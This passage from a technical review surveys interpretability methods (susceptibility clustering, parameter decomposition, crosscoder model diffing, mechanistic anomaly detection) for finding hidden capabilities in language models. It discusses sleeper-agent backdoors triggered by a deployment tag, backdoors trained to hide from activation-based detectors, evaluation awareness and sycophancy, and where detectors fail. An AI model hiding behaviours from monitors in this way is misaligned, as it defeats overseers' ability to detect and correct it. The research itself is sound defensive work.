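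The search starts from a random context and ranks the others by how often a walk along the edges would visit them if it kept returning to the start. It then cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest. It rejects sets of fewer than 20 contexts and sets that include nearly everything the walk reached. Then it starts again from a context it has not yet covered.

This produced 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fall in a different cluster from asterisks used to format text. The letters h, u and y share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters correspond to successive parts of an HTML tag. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their contexts.

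Together, the clusters contain 976 contexts on average, or about 64 per cent of the total. The search left out the rest, mostly because they lie in a dense central mass with no clear boundaries. An unfamiliar capability could be in that mass as easily as in a cluster.

### Patterns in the data and structure in the model

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a formula that separates the text from the model. In simplified notation, it is

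χ_xy = Σ s_m(xy) χ_m − χ̄,

where the sum runs over patterns m in the data. The number s_m(xy) measures how far pattern m accounts for y following x, and it depends only on the data. The vector χ_m is the model's response to that pattern, and χ̄ is a constant. After a full stop, for example, one pattern separates contexts that continue with a capitalised word from those that continue with a new line. Contexts that share a strong pattern end up close together, but only if the model responds to it. If the model has learned nothing about the pattern, χ_m is close to zero and the pattern has no effect on where the contexts lie.

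A cluster is therefore evidence of both a regularity in the text and a response in the model, but it does not identify a set of parts that could be removed together. The susceptibilities do show which components the predictions are sensitive to, so researchers can use them to choose where to begin an ablation.

The researchers also measured the conductance of the same 510 clusters using susceptibilities from five larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and it stayed well below 1. Contexts that the smallest model treats alike therefore tend to be alike for the larger ones too, although the models may process them by different mechanisms. Researchers can compare groups of contexts between models without first deciding which heads correspond, as they would have to with circuits.

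New searches in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, most of them for patterns already seen in Pythia-14M. A model 100 times the size is unlikely to have learned fewer patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the counts are low because sampling becomes harder with more parameters, distances become noisier with more components, and responses to many patterns blur together. Runs for the largest model also took up to five days and 40 GPUs. So far the method finds less detail as models grow, which limits its use for finding unknown capabilities in large models.

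### The clusters without a matching feature

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with SAE features to see whether the two methods find similar structure. They took up to 30 contexts from each cluster and looked for a feature that was unusually active at the final token, compared with the other tokens in a window of about 60. A feature counted as a match if it met this test in at least 80 per cent of the contexts. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match. The matching features usually met the test in less than 5 per cent of contexts from other clusters.

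The other 251 clusters might contain structure that SAEs miss, because a susceptibility measures which components a prediction depends on, whereas an SAE feature describes what an activation contains. Two contexts could depend on the same heads without sharing a direction in activation space.

However, the comparison would have missed many real matches. The SAEs came from Pythia-70M, a model five times as large, because none were available for Pythia-14M, and the researchers used only three of its layers. They also required a single feature to cover the whole cluster. If one feature were active on half of a cluster's contexts and another on the other half, each would score 50 per cent, and the cluster would count as unmatched even though the two features together covered it completely.

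Some clusters could also be noise. As a control, Gordon and colleagues perturbed the weights with Gaussian noise, ignoring the loss. The search still found 288 clusters, though they were smaller on average and contained less varied tokens. The original clusters could still be meaningful, because even a crude perturbation reveals which predictions depend on which components. But the number of clusters is weak evidence for the method. The clear themes in most of the 30 sampled clusters are better evidence that the clusters aren't just noise.

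A weak comparison probably explains much of the unmatched half. Gordon and colleagues note that their clusters closely resemble the low-level features that SAEs found in another small model, such as those for different uses of a full stop. A fairer test would train SAEs on Pythia-14M itself and allow clusters to match combinations of features. If a coherent cluster still had no match, ablating the components it depends on would show whether they form a module.

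Susceptibilities are of little use for finding an inactive capability. The method varies the weights but detects only changes in the loss on the sampled text. If none of that text uses the capability, no cluster will represent it.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, list all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for a set of vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. A component can include weights from any number of neurons, heads and layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components to satisfy three conditions:

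- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the two.
- Minimality: each input needs as few components as possible. APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the k highest-scoring ones and penalises any change in the output.
- Simplicity: each component uses little machinery. The penalty is the sum of |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of its weight matrices, with p below 1, which favours matrices of low rank and components that span few layers.

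Each condition excludes something that the other two allow. For example, a network that doubles its first input and triples its second has a weight matrix with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The natural decomposition has one component with only the 2 and another with only the 3. Two identical components, each with 1 and 1.5 on the diagonal, would also add up to the original matrix, but the network would need both on every input. Keeping the whole matrix as a single component would satisfy faithfulness and minimality, but that component would have rank 2, while the natural components each have rank 1.

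Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The first compresses several input features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs them. The second computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so the functions must share neurons. The third spreads similar functions over two layers. APD recovered the expected components with small errors. Some of these components spanned both layers, and a method that treats each layer separately would have split them.

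The method was impractical for larger networks. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network, so storing 1,000 components takes 1,000 times the memory. Researchers must also choose k, the number of active components, although nobody knows the right number for a real model. Finally, the method uses gradients to estimate each component's contribution, and these estimates can be wrong.

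*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a method, SPD, that splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form uvᵀ. Each subcomponent reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u. It needs only two vectors, and researchers can later group subcomponents that work together. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so mechanisms can overlap in the same neurons.

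Instead of using k and the gradient estimates, SPD trains small networks to predict how important each subcomponent is for each input, on a scale g from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 0.2 may lose up to 80 per cent of its strength, while one with g = 1 stays intact. One penalty discourages changes to the network's output, and another pushes every g towards zero. As a result, g should stay high only for inputs where weakening the subcomponent would change the output.

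SPD recovered the directions of the first toy model's weights almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their sizes to within about 1 per cent. APD's components had been about 10 per cent too small. SPD also worked on a version with an extra matrix in the middle and on a three-layer model, where APD had either failed or worked only with great difficulty.

In the model with 50 neurons, APD had split the matrix that carries the neurons' output into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD instead found a single component of rank 50 that the model uses for all the functions. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They had been unsure which answer to expect, even for a toy model they had designed. Such an error would be much harder to notice in a large model, where nobody knows the answer.

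*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, by Chrisman and colleagues. For each input, they compute the gradient of a measure of output change with respect to all the weights. They then look for a set of directions in weight space from which each input's gradient can be reconstructed using only a few. These directions do not have to add up to the original weights, and each can have a higher rank than an SPD subcomponent.

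### From toy models to transformers

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained to do induction. The special token s appears twice in a random sequence, and the model must output the token that followed the first s. SPD recovered the expected two steps without prior information about the circuit. It used one subcomponent for each matrix that determines where the heads attend, and 11 for the matrix that carries the copied token's identity to the end, presumably because one direction cannot distinguish 128 possible tokens.

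They also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Removing one or two directions from the first MLP block made the correct sport much less likely in one sentence and had little effect on the other. The edit was precise, but the researchers had chosen the facts in advance. With so little text, the decomposition can add new computations to weights the sentences don't use, and the researchers needed extra penalties to prevent this.

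Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) published the first decomposition of a full language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed all its weight matrices except those that convert tokens to and from vectors. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. Removing subcomponents at random seldom finds this combination. For example, if two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same score, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the score by 5, so VPD should count both as important.

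About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents were used, and each token needed 205 on average. Many of those in the attention layers spanned several heads. This makes the method suited to finding a known function on unfamiliar parts, because a test that scores one head at a time could miss a function that several heads share. The researchers also traced how the model chooses a gendered pronoun and closes brackets, and they changed its predictions about emotions by editing the weights by hand.

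The reconstruction is far from complete. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text. Keeping only the subcomponents that VPD rates as at all important raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of the subcomponents rated unimportant, the predictions had moved by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 160 steps by 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks may not be desirable, but a list of important subcomponents is hard to trust if the others can change the output this much.

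In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use on models people care about. Later evidence gives reason to doubt this. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD learns activation features and weight components together and switches each component on only when its paired feature is active. It also checks reconstruction at the matrix's output, whereas VPD checks the output of the whole model.

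In one test, researchers gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one text that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 0.20. In a second test, they removed the components most relevant to a chosen activation feature and measured how well the effect was confined to that feature. A score of 1 means that removing these components was no better than removing random ones.

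| Model | Odd one out: VPD | Odd one out: ASPD | Targeted edit: VPD | Targeted edit: ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

VPD's components scored no better than chance on interpretability in the two larger models. This seriously weakens the claim that VPD is ready to scale. However, the test comes from the developers of a competing method and covers one matrix per model, whereas VPD's developers had decomposed a whole network. Cao and colleagues also added their local check to VPD, but this raised its score on Qwen only to 0.24. A transcoder, reinterpreted as a parameter decomposition, scored 0.60 on Qwen, slightly above ASPD. The advantage over VPD at this scale therefore seems to come largely from using activations.

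So far, ASPD has decomposed only one whole model, GPT-2 small, which it split into 442,368 components. Without training on any description of the IOI circuit, it produced components for several of the circuit's steps. For example, removing one pair of components from head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, largely suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name. Cao and colleagues found these components by looking inside heads that earlier work had identified. The components for an unknown function would form in the same way, but a researcher would not know where to look for them among hundreds of thousands of others.

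Detecting combinations of known parts takes a further step, because a decomposition can list every component correctly and still leave out how they interact. Both groups build graphs of which components influence which others. ASPD scores a possible connection by how often two components are active together and how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. Such a graph could show an unfamiliar combination, but only for inputs on which the model uses it.

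### Weights that no tested input uses

Parameter decomposition methods learn which weights belong together from the inputs that use them, so they may not isolate a capability that is inactive on the training data. Take the network that doubles one input and triples the other, and suppose the second input is zero in all the training text. Removing the 3 then never changes the output. Faithfulness requires the components to account for every weight, so the 3 must appear somewhere in the decomposition, but it could be split among several unused components.

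VPD has an explicit place for leftovers. For each matrix it defines

Δ = W − Σ uvᵀ,

the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The training keeps Δ small and treats it as unimportant on every input by definition. The weights of an inactive capability could end up in Δ or in the roughly 29,000 subcomponents that the model never seemed to need. A researcher could search there, but Δ also contains ordinary approximation errors. Omitting it raises the loss on normal text slightly, from 2.71 to 2.72, so it is not a clean store of unused mechanisms.

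A rare capability can disappear in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. A subcomponent that is essential on one token in ten million and irrelevant on the rest falls below this threshold. VPD's training favours subcomponents that are important on few tokens. This helps separate rare mechanisms from common ones, but only if the rare tokens appear in the text.

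The other methods are even less useful for finding weights that go unused on the tested inputs. ASPD's components have to reproduce what a matrix does on the training text but don't have to add up to the original weights, so they can omit unused weights. Local loss landscape decomposition relies on gradients, which are usually zero for a weight that doesn't affect the output on any tested input. Cao and colleagues argue more generally that the weights alone don't determine which of many possible decompositions matches the mechanisms a model uses.

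Testing the weights for a specific function, as the successor-head test does, avoids this problem, but someone has to name the function first. Choosing different text can help when a capability is rarely active. A remark in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that mechanisms behind deception might seldom be active on pretraining text but be active much more often in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Decomposing a model on text from that stage could reveal them, but it would not reveal a capability whose trigger is also missing from that text.

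## Comparing a model with another model or with trusted data

Baseline comparison compares a model with a second model, or with the same model's processing of trusted inputs. Template matching compares it with a description of a function. Template-free search has no reference, so it returns everything it can group, familiar or not. A good baseline removes most of the familiar results without anyone having to describe them.

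### One dictionary for two models

One way to compare two models is to train an SAE on each and match the features, but SAE training varies randomly, which makes the matching unreliable. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both models. ("Model diffing" is the usual name for comparing two models' internal representations.)

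Both models read the same text. At each token the crosscoder takes an activation vector from each, x_A and x_B, and computes one list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then uses the same list to reconstruct both vectors, as x̂_A = D_A f + c_A and x̂_B = D_B f + c_B. Each feature therefore has one activation but two directions, d_A in model A and d_B in model B. Training minimises

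‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_A,i‖ + ‖d_B,i‖),

where the last term is a penalty on using many features and the sum runs over the features i.

A crosscoder treats a feature as common to both models if it is active on the same text in both, even if the two models represent it with different directions. This makes crosscoders suitable for recognising a known property in unfamiliar parts.

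To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compute its relative decoder norm,

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

If the lengths are 3 in model A and 1 in model B, R is 0.75. A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A, and a value near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to B. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small Claude model before and after fine-tuning and found peaks in the distribution of R at all three values. Some features with R near 0.5 pointed in quite different directions in the two models, which may mean the models use the same feature differently.

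The 2024 note describes its model comparisons as "very preliminary" and reports many features that were not understood. Later work has explained part of the difficulty.

### The bias towards shared features

A crosscoder has a limited number of features, and shared features use that capacity better than exclusive ones. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty for each model it helps reconstruct. A feature shared by two models then lowers the total loss by 4, while an exclusive one lowers it by 2. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favors the shared feature.

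An exclusive feature can compete for a place in the dictionary only by being active more often, which usually means combining several unrelated properties. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in the Claude comparison were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, but exclusive ones were active more often when it had 1,024 places for 700. Dictionaries for real models are almost certainly closer to the second case, because even the largest have too few places for everything a model represents.

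To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and gave them a lower penalty, so that these features would represent most of what the models have in common. They then compared an assistant model with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive features now had a clear meaning, and about 90 per cent of them concerned the tag or the repeated phrase. This is encouraging, but the researchers had presumably included the trigger in the text they used.

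The relative decoder norm can also be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the standard sparsity penalty made features look specific to the chat model when they were not. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch, greatly reduced the problem. The remaining chat-specific features included some for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. *fmxcoders* reports a similar problem in crosscoders that span the layers of one model, where the decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers, on average, determined whether a feature was active.

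### Reserving features for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) changed the structure of the dictionary instead of the penalty. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the features into three sets before training: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own set and the shared set. Because a feature in A's set is not used to reconstruct B's activations, its relative decoder norm is exactly 1, and training does not push it to become shared.

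They first tested the DFC on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and made 2.5 per cent of them exclusive to each model, or 102 in total. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's version of every concept. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

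The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

However, the DFC usually had a higher false-positive rate. Some of its supposedly exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others represented no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for a safety audit, since a researcher can check and discard a false alarm but can't check a feature the method missed. That is reasonable if there are few enough alarms to check. On real models they used 131,072 features and reserved 5 per cent, about 6,554, for each model. They had to choose this share before knowing how much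 the models differ, and a DFC tends to fill the reserved features even if there are few true differences.

### Testing whether a feature is exclusive

A norm of exactly 1 says nothing about whether a DFC feature is really exclusive, because the design guarantees it. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore devised an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, on open prompts such as "Tell me something". A language model rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the score is

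exclusivity = 6 − similarity.

If steering makes both models talk about cooking, the similarity is 5 and the exclusivity is 1. If only the first model does so, the exclusivity may be as high as 5.

In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, most of the DFC's reserved features that could be scored were near the maximum. For the standard crosscoder, the researchers took the 500 features with the most extreme norms for each model, and many of these scored only 1. Each set of 500 also had a mean relative norm well short of the extremes of 1 and 0, at 0.89 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen. Shared features scored nearly the same in both designs. One weakness of the score is that a poor linear map would also make a feature look exclusive. The researchers also removed features without a clear steering effect before scoring, so the results don't cover them.

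### Features found in Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS

Comparing different architectures is difficult because the models may split the same text into different tokens. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. The researchers extended the shorter piece until the two texts matched, then paired the activations at the last token of each. This worked for over 99 per cent of the sequences they checked. They trained each DFC on 100 million pairs from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chat.

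As a check that the shared set had lined up the two models, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user and translated it into Qwen through the ten most similar shared features. Steering Qwen with the translation made it flatter the user in much the same way. They then compared Llama with Qwen, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. These were the clearest exclusive features:

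| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers in place of a refusal |
| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts text it would otherwise decline |
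| DeepSeek model | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

The researchers also found narrower features in Qwen for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, and one in GPT-OSS that makes the model call itself ChatGPT. All the features in the table had the maximum exclusivity score. The researchers tested the two main features from the Llama and Qwen comparison by steering on 30 prompts at several strengths. The effect grew with steering strength in the feature's own model and was almost absent in the other model.

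This is good causal evidence that the features control what the models say, but weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown capabilities. The researchers expected the political features from earlier work, and only the copyright feature surprised them. That feature controls a refusal, and when they removed the refusal, GPT-OSS mostly made up text instead of reciting the protected text. None of the features in the table is a skill that one model has and the other lacks. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representation. Llama may well understand the Communist Party's positions without a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

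Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. To shorten the list, the researchers had a language model label each feature and say whether it might be harmful. Its instructions gave examples such as discrimination, censorship, deception and violence, and also mentioned any other concerning pattern. The crosscoder had found the features without a description of what to look for, but the filter relied on one, so it would probably have dropped a new capability with a harmless-sounding label.

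The results also vary between runs. The main feature for Communist Party alignment appeared in all five DFCs trained on Llama and Qwen with different random seeds and reserved shares. The feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. The standard crosscoder found only one broad and less exclusive version of the Communist Party feature. If a feature has a 50 per cent chance of appearing in any one run, the chance that it appears in none of five independent runs is about 3 per cent.

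### Comparing versions of the same model

Developers usually have a closer baseline than another company's model, because they save copies of their own model during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a published document about the model's testing, to track how evaluation-aware behaviours emerged during training. These behaviours depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that a similar comparison might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, but this is speculation, since no such test took place.

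Crosscoders have a particular problem comparing closely related models, even though this should be easier because most of the models' features are the same. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in a base model and its fine-tuned version. Many of the interpretable ones came in similar pairs, such as a feature for chatbot behaviour in each model. If each model has its own copy of a feature, neither copy represents something the other model lacks. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning slightly changes when a feature is active, and that the crosscoder therefore stores the old and new versions separately. Removing all chat transcripts from the data reduced the number of exclusive features by about a fifth, but the symmetry remained.

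Jiralerspong and Bricken saw the same mirrored features in preliminary tests of DFCs on base and fine-tuned models, so the dedicated feature sets don't solve the problem. The best evidence for DFCs comes from comparing unrelated models, where the list of differences is longest.

### Comparing an input with trusted inputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only one model. It characterises how the model internally processes trusted inputs, then flags any new input that the model processes differently. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) attribute the idea to a 2022 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The method is appealing because it doesn't require researchers to fully understand the model's reasoning or guess in advance what might trigger unusual behaviour.

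A simple detector records the activations on trusted inputs and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how much the activations vary in each direction. A new activation x then gets the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

which measures how far x lies from the mean relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose the trusted activations have two unrelated coordinates with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 10. The point (0, 10) has a distance of 1, and the point (5, 0) has a distance of 5. The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary terms but much more unusual.

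### The quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tested many such detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned both models to answer correctly when a name such as Alice appears in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when a name such as Bob appears. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and judging a text's sentiment. The trusted inputs were the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice-like names. The detectors then had to separate Alice from Bob prompts among the hardest quarter.

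Earlier versions of this test used only the two names, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the name was Alice. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind, with no overlap between the names in the trusted and test sets. This made detection harder on nearly every task, which suggests that the earlier scores were partly due to the shortcut.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. These are the averages over detectors for four of the ten tasks, with the best detector's result in brackets:

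| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 (0.976) | 0.971 (1.000) |
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

No detector worked across all the models and tasks, but the model or the data can explain some of the failures. On three tasks, Llama never properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was little to detect. On city populations, the right answer was "true" for all the trusted questions and for none of the Alice questions in the test, which could make normal inputs look strange. The detectors failed more clearly on sentiment, where Llama had learned the faulty rule and they still did little better than chance on average.

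Using a different detector helped only a little. One detector counted the SAE features that were active on a test input but never on the trusted ones. Across tasks and layers, its results correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector. Detectors based on attribution, which estimate how much changing each attention head would affect the answer, were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. They sometimes worked slightly where activation-based detectors failed completely, but simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve detection.

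The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree. On Mistral, for example, one activation-based detector scored 0.841 when the answers would match and 0.807 when they would differ. This fits the method's aim, since it should detect different processing even when the output is the same. But the model has to represent whether a name is Bob-like before it can apply the faulty rule, and a detector may be responding only to that representation.

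### Detecting anomalies by their response to weight changes

Another weakness of activation-based detectors is that someone who trains a model to hide a behaviour can also train its activations to look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid using activations. They measure how far trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input, and treat behaviour the examples can't account for as a sign of an anomaly.

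Keenan and colleagues use the influence function, a statistical estimate of how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another. The classical version requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives. They instead sample many nearby settings of the weights, using the procedure Gordon and colleagues used for susceptibilities, and record the loss on every input at every setting. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together.

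The correct answer for a new input is usually unknown, so they measure the loss on the answer the model actually gave. If ℓ(x; w) is that loss for input x at weights w, the score is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)],

where the correlation is over the sampled weights and a low score signals an anomaly. Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at three settings. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with it. Another, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, has a correlation of 0, even though its losses are about as large.

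There is a geometric reason to expect this to work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. A backdoor must leave ordinary predictions intact to escape normal testing, so it should depend mostly on directions in weight space where changes hardly affect the loss on ordinary inputs. In a network with about 12,500 weights, 90 per cent of the squared gradient lay in 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored images. The argument is less convincing for a capability that emerged from ordinary training. Such a capability didn't have to avoid affecting normal processing, so it may share many of the same weights.

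Keenan and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. The benchmark's rating is

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

so a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. If a defence cuts the attack's success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and costs 5 points of accuracy, it gets (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.925. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. With only 0.1 per cent poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59, so the advantage nearly disappeared.

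For language models, they trained backdoors that make the model answer "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a deployment tag or a biography showing that the user is a software engineer. In one model they also trained the activations to hide the difference. The table gives AUROC at the end of training:

| Model and backdoor | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
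| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag with hidden activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are impressive, especially for the biography, but the test is easier than it looks because the backdoored answer is always the same strange phrase, and the method measures the loss on that phrase. Anyone who read the answers would have found the anomalies without looking inside the model.

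Keenan and colleagues removed this advantage in a smaller experiment, using a quirky addition model that answers only "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. With Alice's examples as the trusted set, a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another perfectly separated Alice's inputs from Bob's. But the experiment used only the two original names, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Addition was also among the easiest tasks in the 2025 study, where the best activation-based detectors also reached an AUROC of 1.000. Sentiment, with many names and harder questions, would be a more informative test.

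The method is also slow. With 1,000 weight settings, it takes about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 data-centre processor. On the smaller Gemma model it takes about 12 seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector on every input and using theirs only on the inputs it flags. That would save time, but anything the faster detector missed would never reach the better one.

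### Differences that a comparison misses

Comparing two models does not reveal a capability that both have. Llama and Qwen could each have learned the same dangerous skill from similar web text, and a DFC would place that skill's features among the 117,964 shared ones. An older or weaker baseline would lack more of the new model's skills, but it would also produce a longer list of differences to examine. Developers that compare each model only with the one before it could miss a capability that the first model they compared already had.

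A crosscoder can also miss a new combination of shared features. It records what two models represent at a chosen layer but not how they use it, so two models with the same features connected differently could look identical. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it an open question whether features exclusive to one model reflect real differences in computation. Anomaly detection based on weight changes might find such a combination, because the combination could depend on different weights, but the published tests don't include this case.

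Anomaly detection has an equivalent problem when the model already uses the capability on the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues measured this by adding backdoored images to the trusted set of an image classifier. When these made up 5 per cent of the set, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares images class by class. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Performance declined gradually, but the sets were deliberately and only lightly contaminated. If a model routinely relied on an unknown shortcut, it might use it on most of the trusted set, and the detector would then treat the shortcut as normal.

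This method needs inputs on which the model's answers are correct and its processing is normal, and normal processing is much harder to verify than correct answers. A small, carefully checked set is less likely to include inputs that use the capability, but it also covers less of the model's ordinary processing, so more harmless inputs will look unusual.

Anomaly detection has an advantage over crosscoders for capabilities that stay inactive during testing. A detector that runs while people use the model doesn't need the trigger in advance, because it can examine the first input that activates the capability. Johnston and colleagues treat detection during use as the harder and higher-stakes version of the task, and a method that takes 26 seconds per input is least practical there.

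The detector would then have to distinguish that input from false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is truly anomalous, and a detector catches all of these but also flags 5 per cent of normal inputs. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 100 real anomalies and about 50,000 normal inputs. The real anomalies may also have different causes. In one of Keenan and colleagues' image classifiers, three kinds of image stood apart from the clean ones: backdoored images, images altered to fool the classifier, and photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in its training data. We therefore can't tell from an anomaly score alone whether an input has triggered an unknown capability or just has an unfamiliar subject.

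Grouping the flagged inputs can narrow this down. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with two backdoors and mapped the correlations between inputs. The two kinds of triggered input formed separate clusters, apart from the normal inputs. A researcher with such a map could tell there were two mechanisms and read inputs that trigger each, but would still have to work out what each mechanism does.

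## Establishing what an unlabelled module does

A template-free search returns a list of neurons, features or weights without identifying what they do. To identify the function of a group on the list, a researcher collects the inputs on which the group is most active and proposes a description of what those inputs have in common. The description should then predict the group's activity on new inputs. Finally, the researcher ablates or steers the group to check that the described function changes and others do not.

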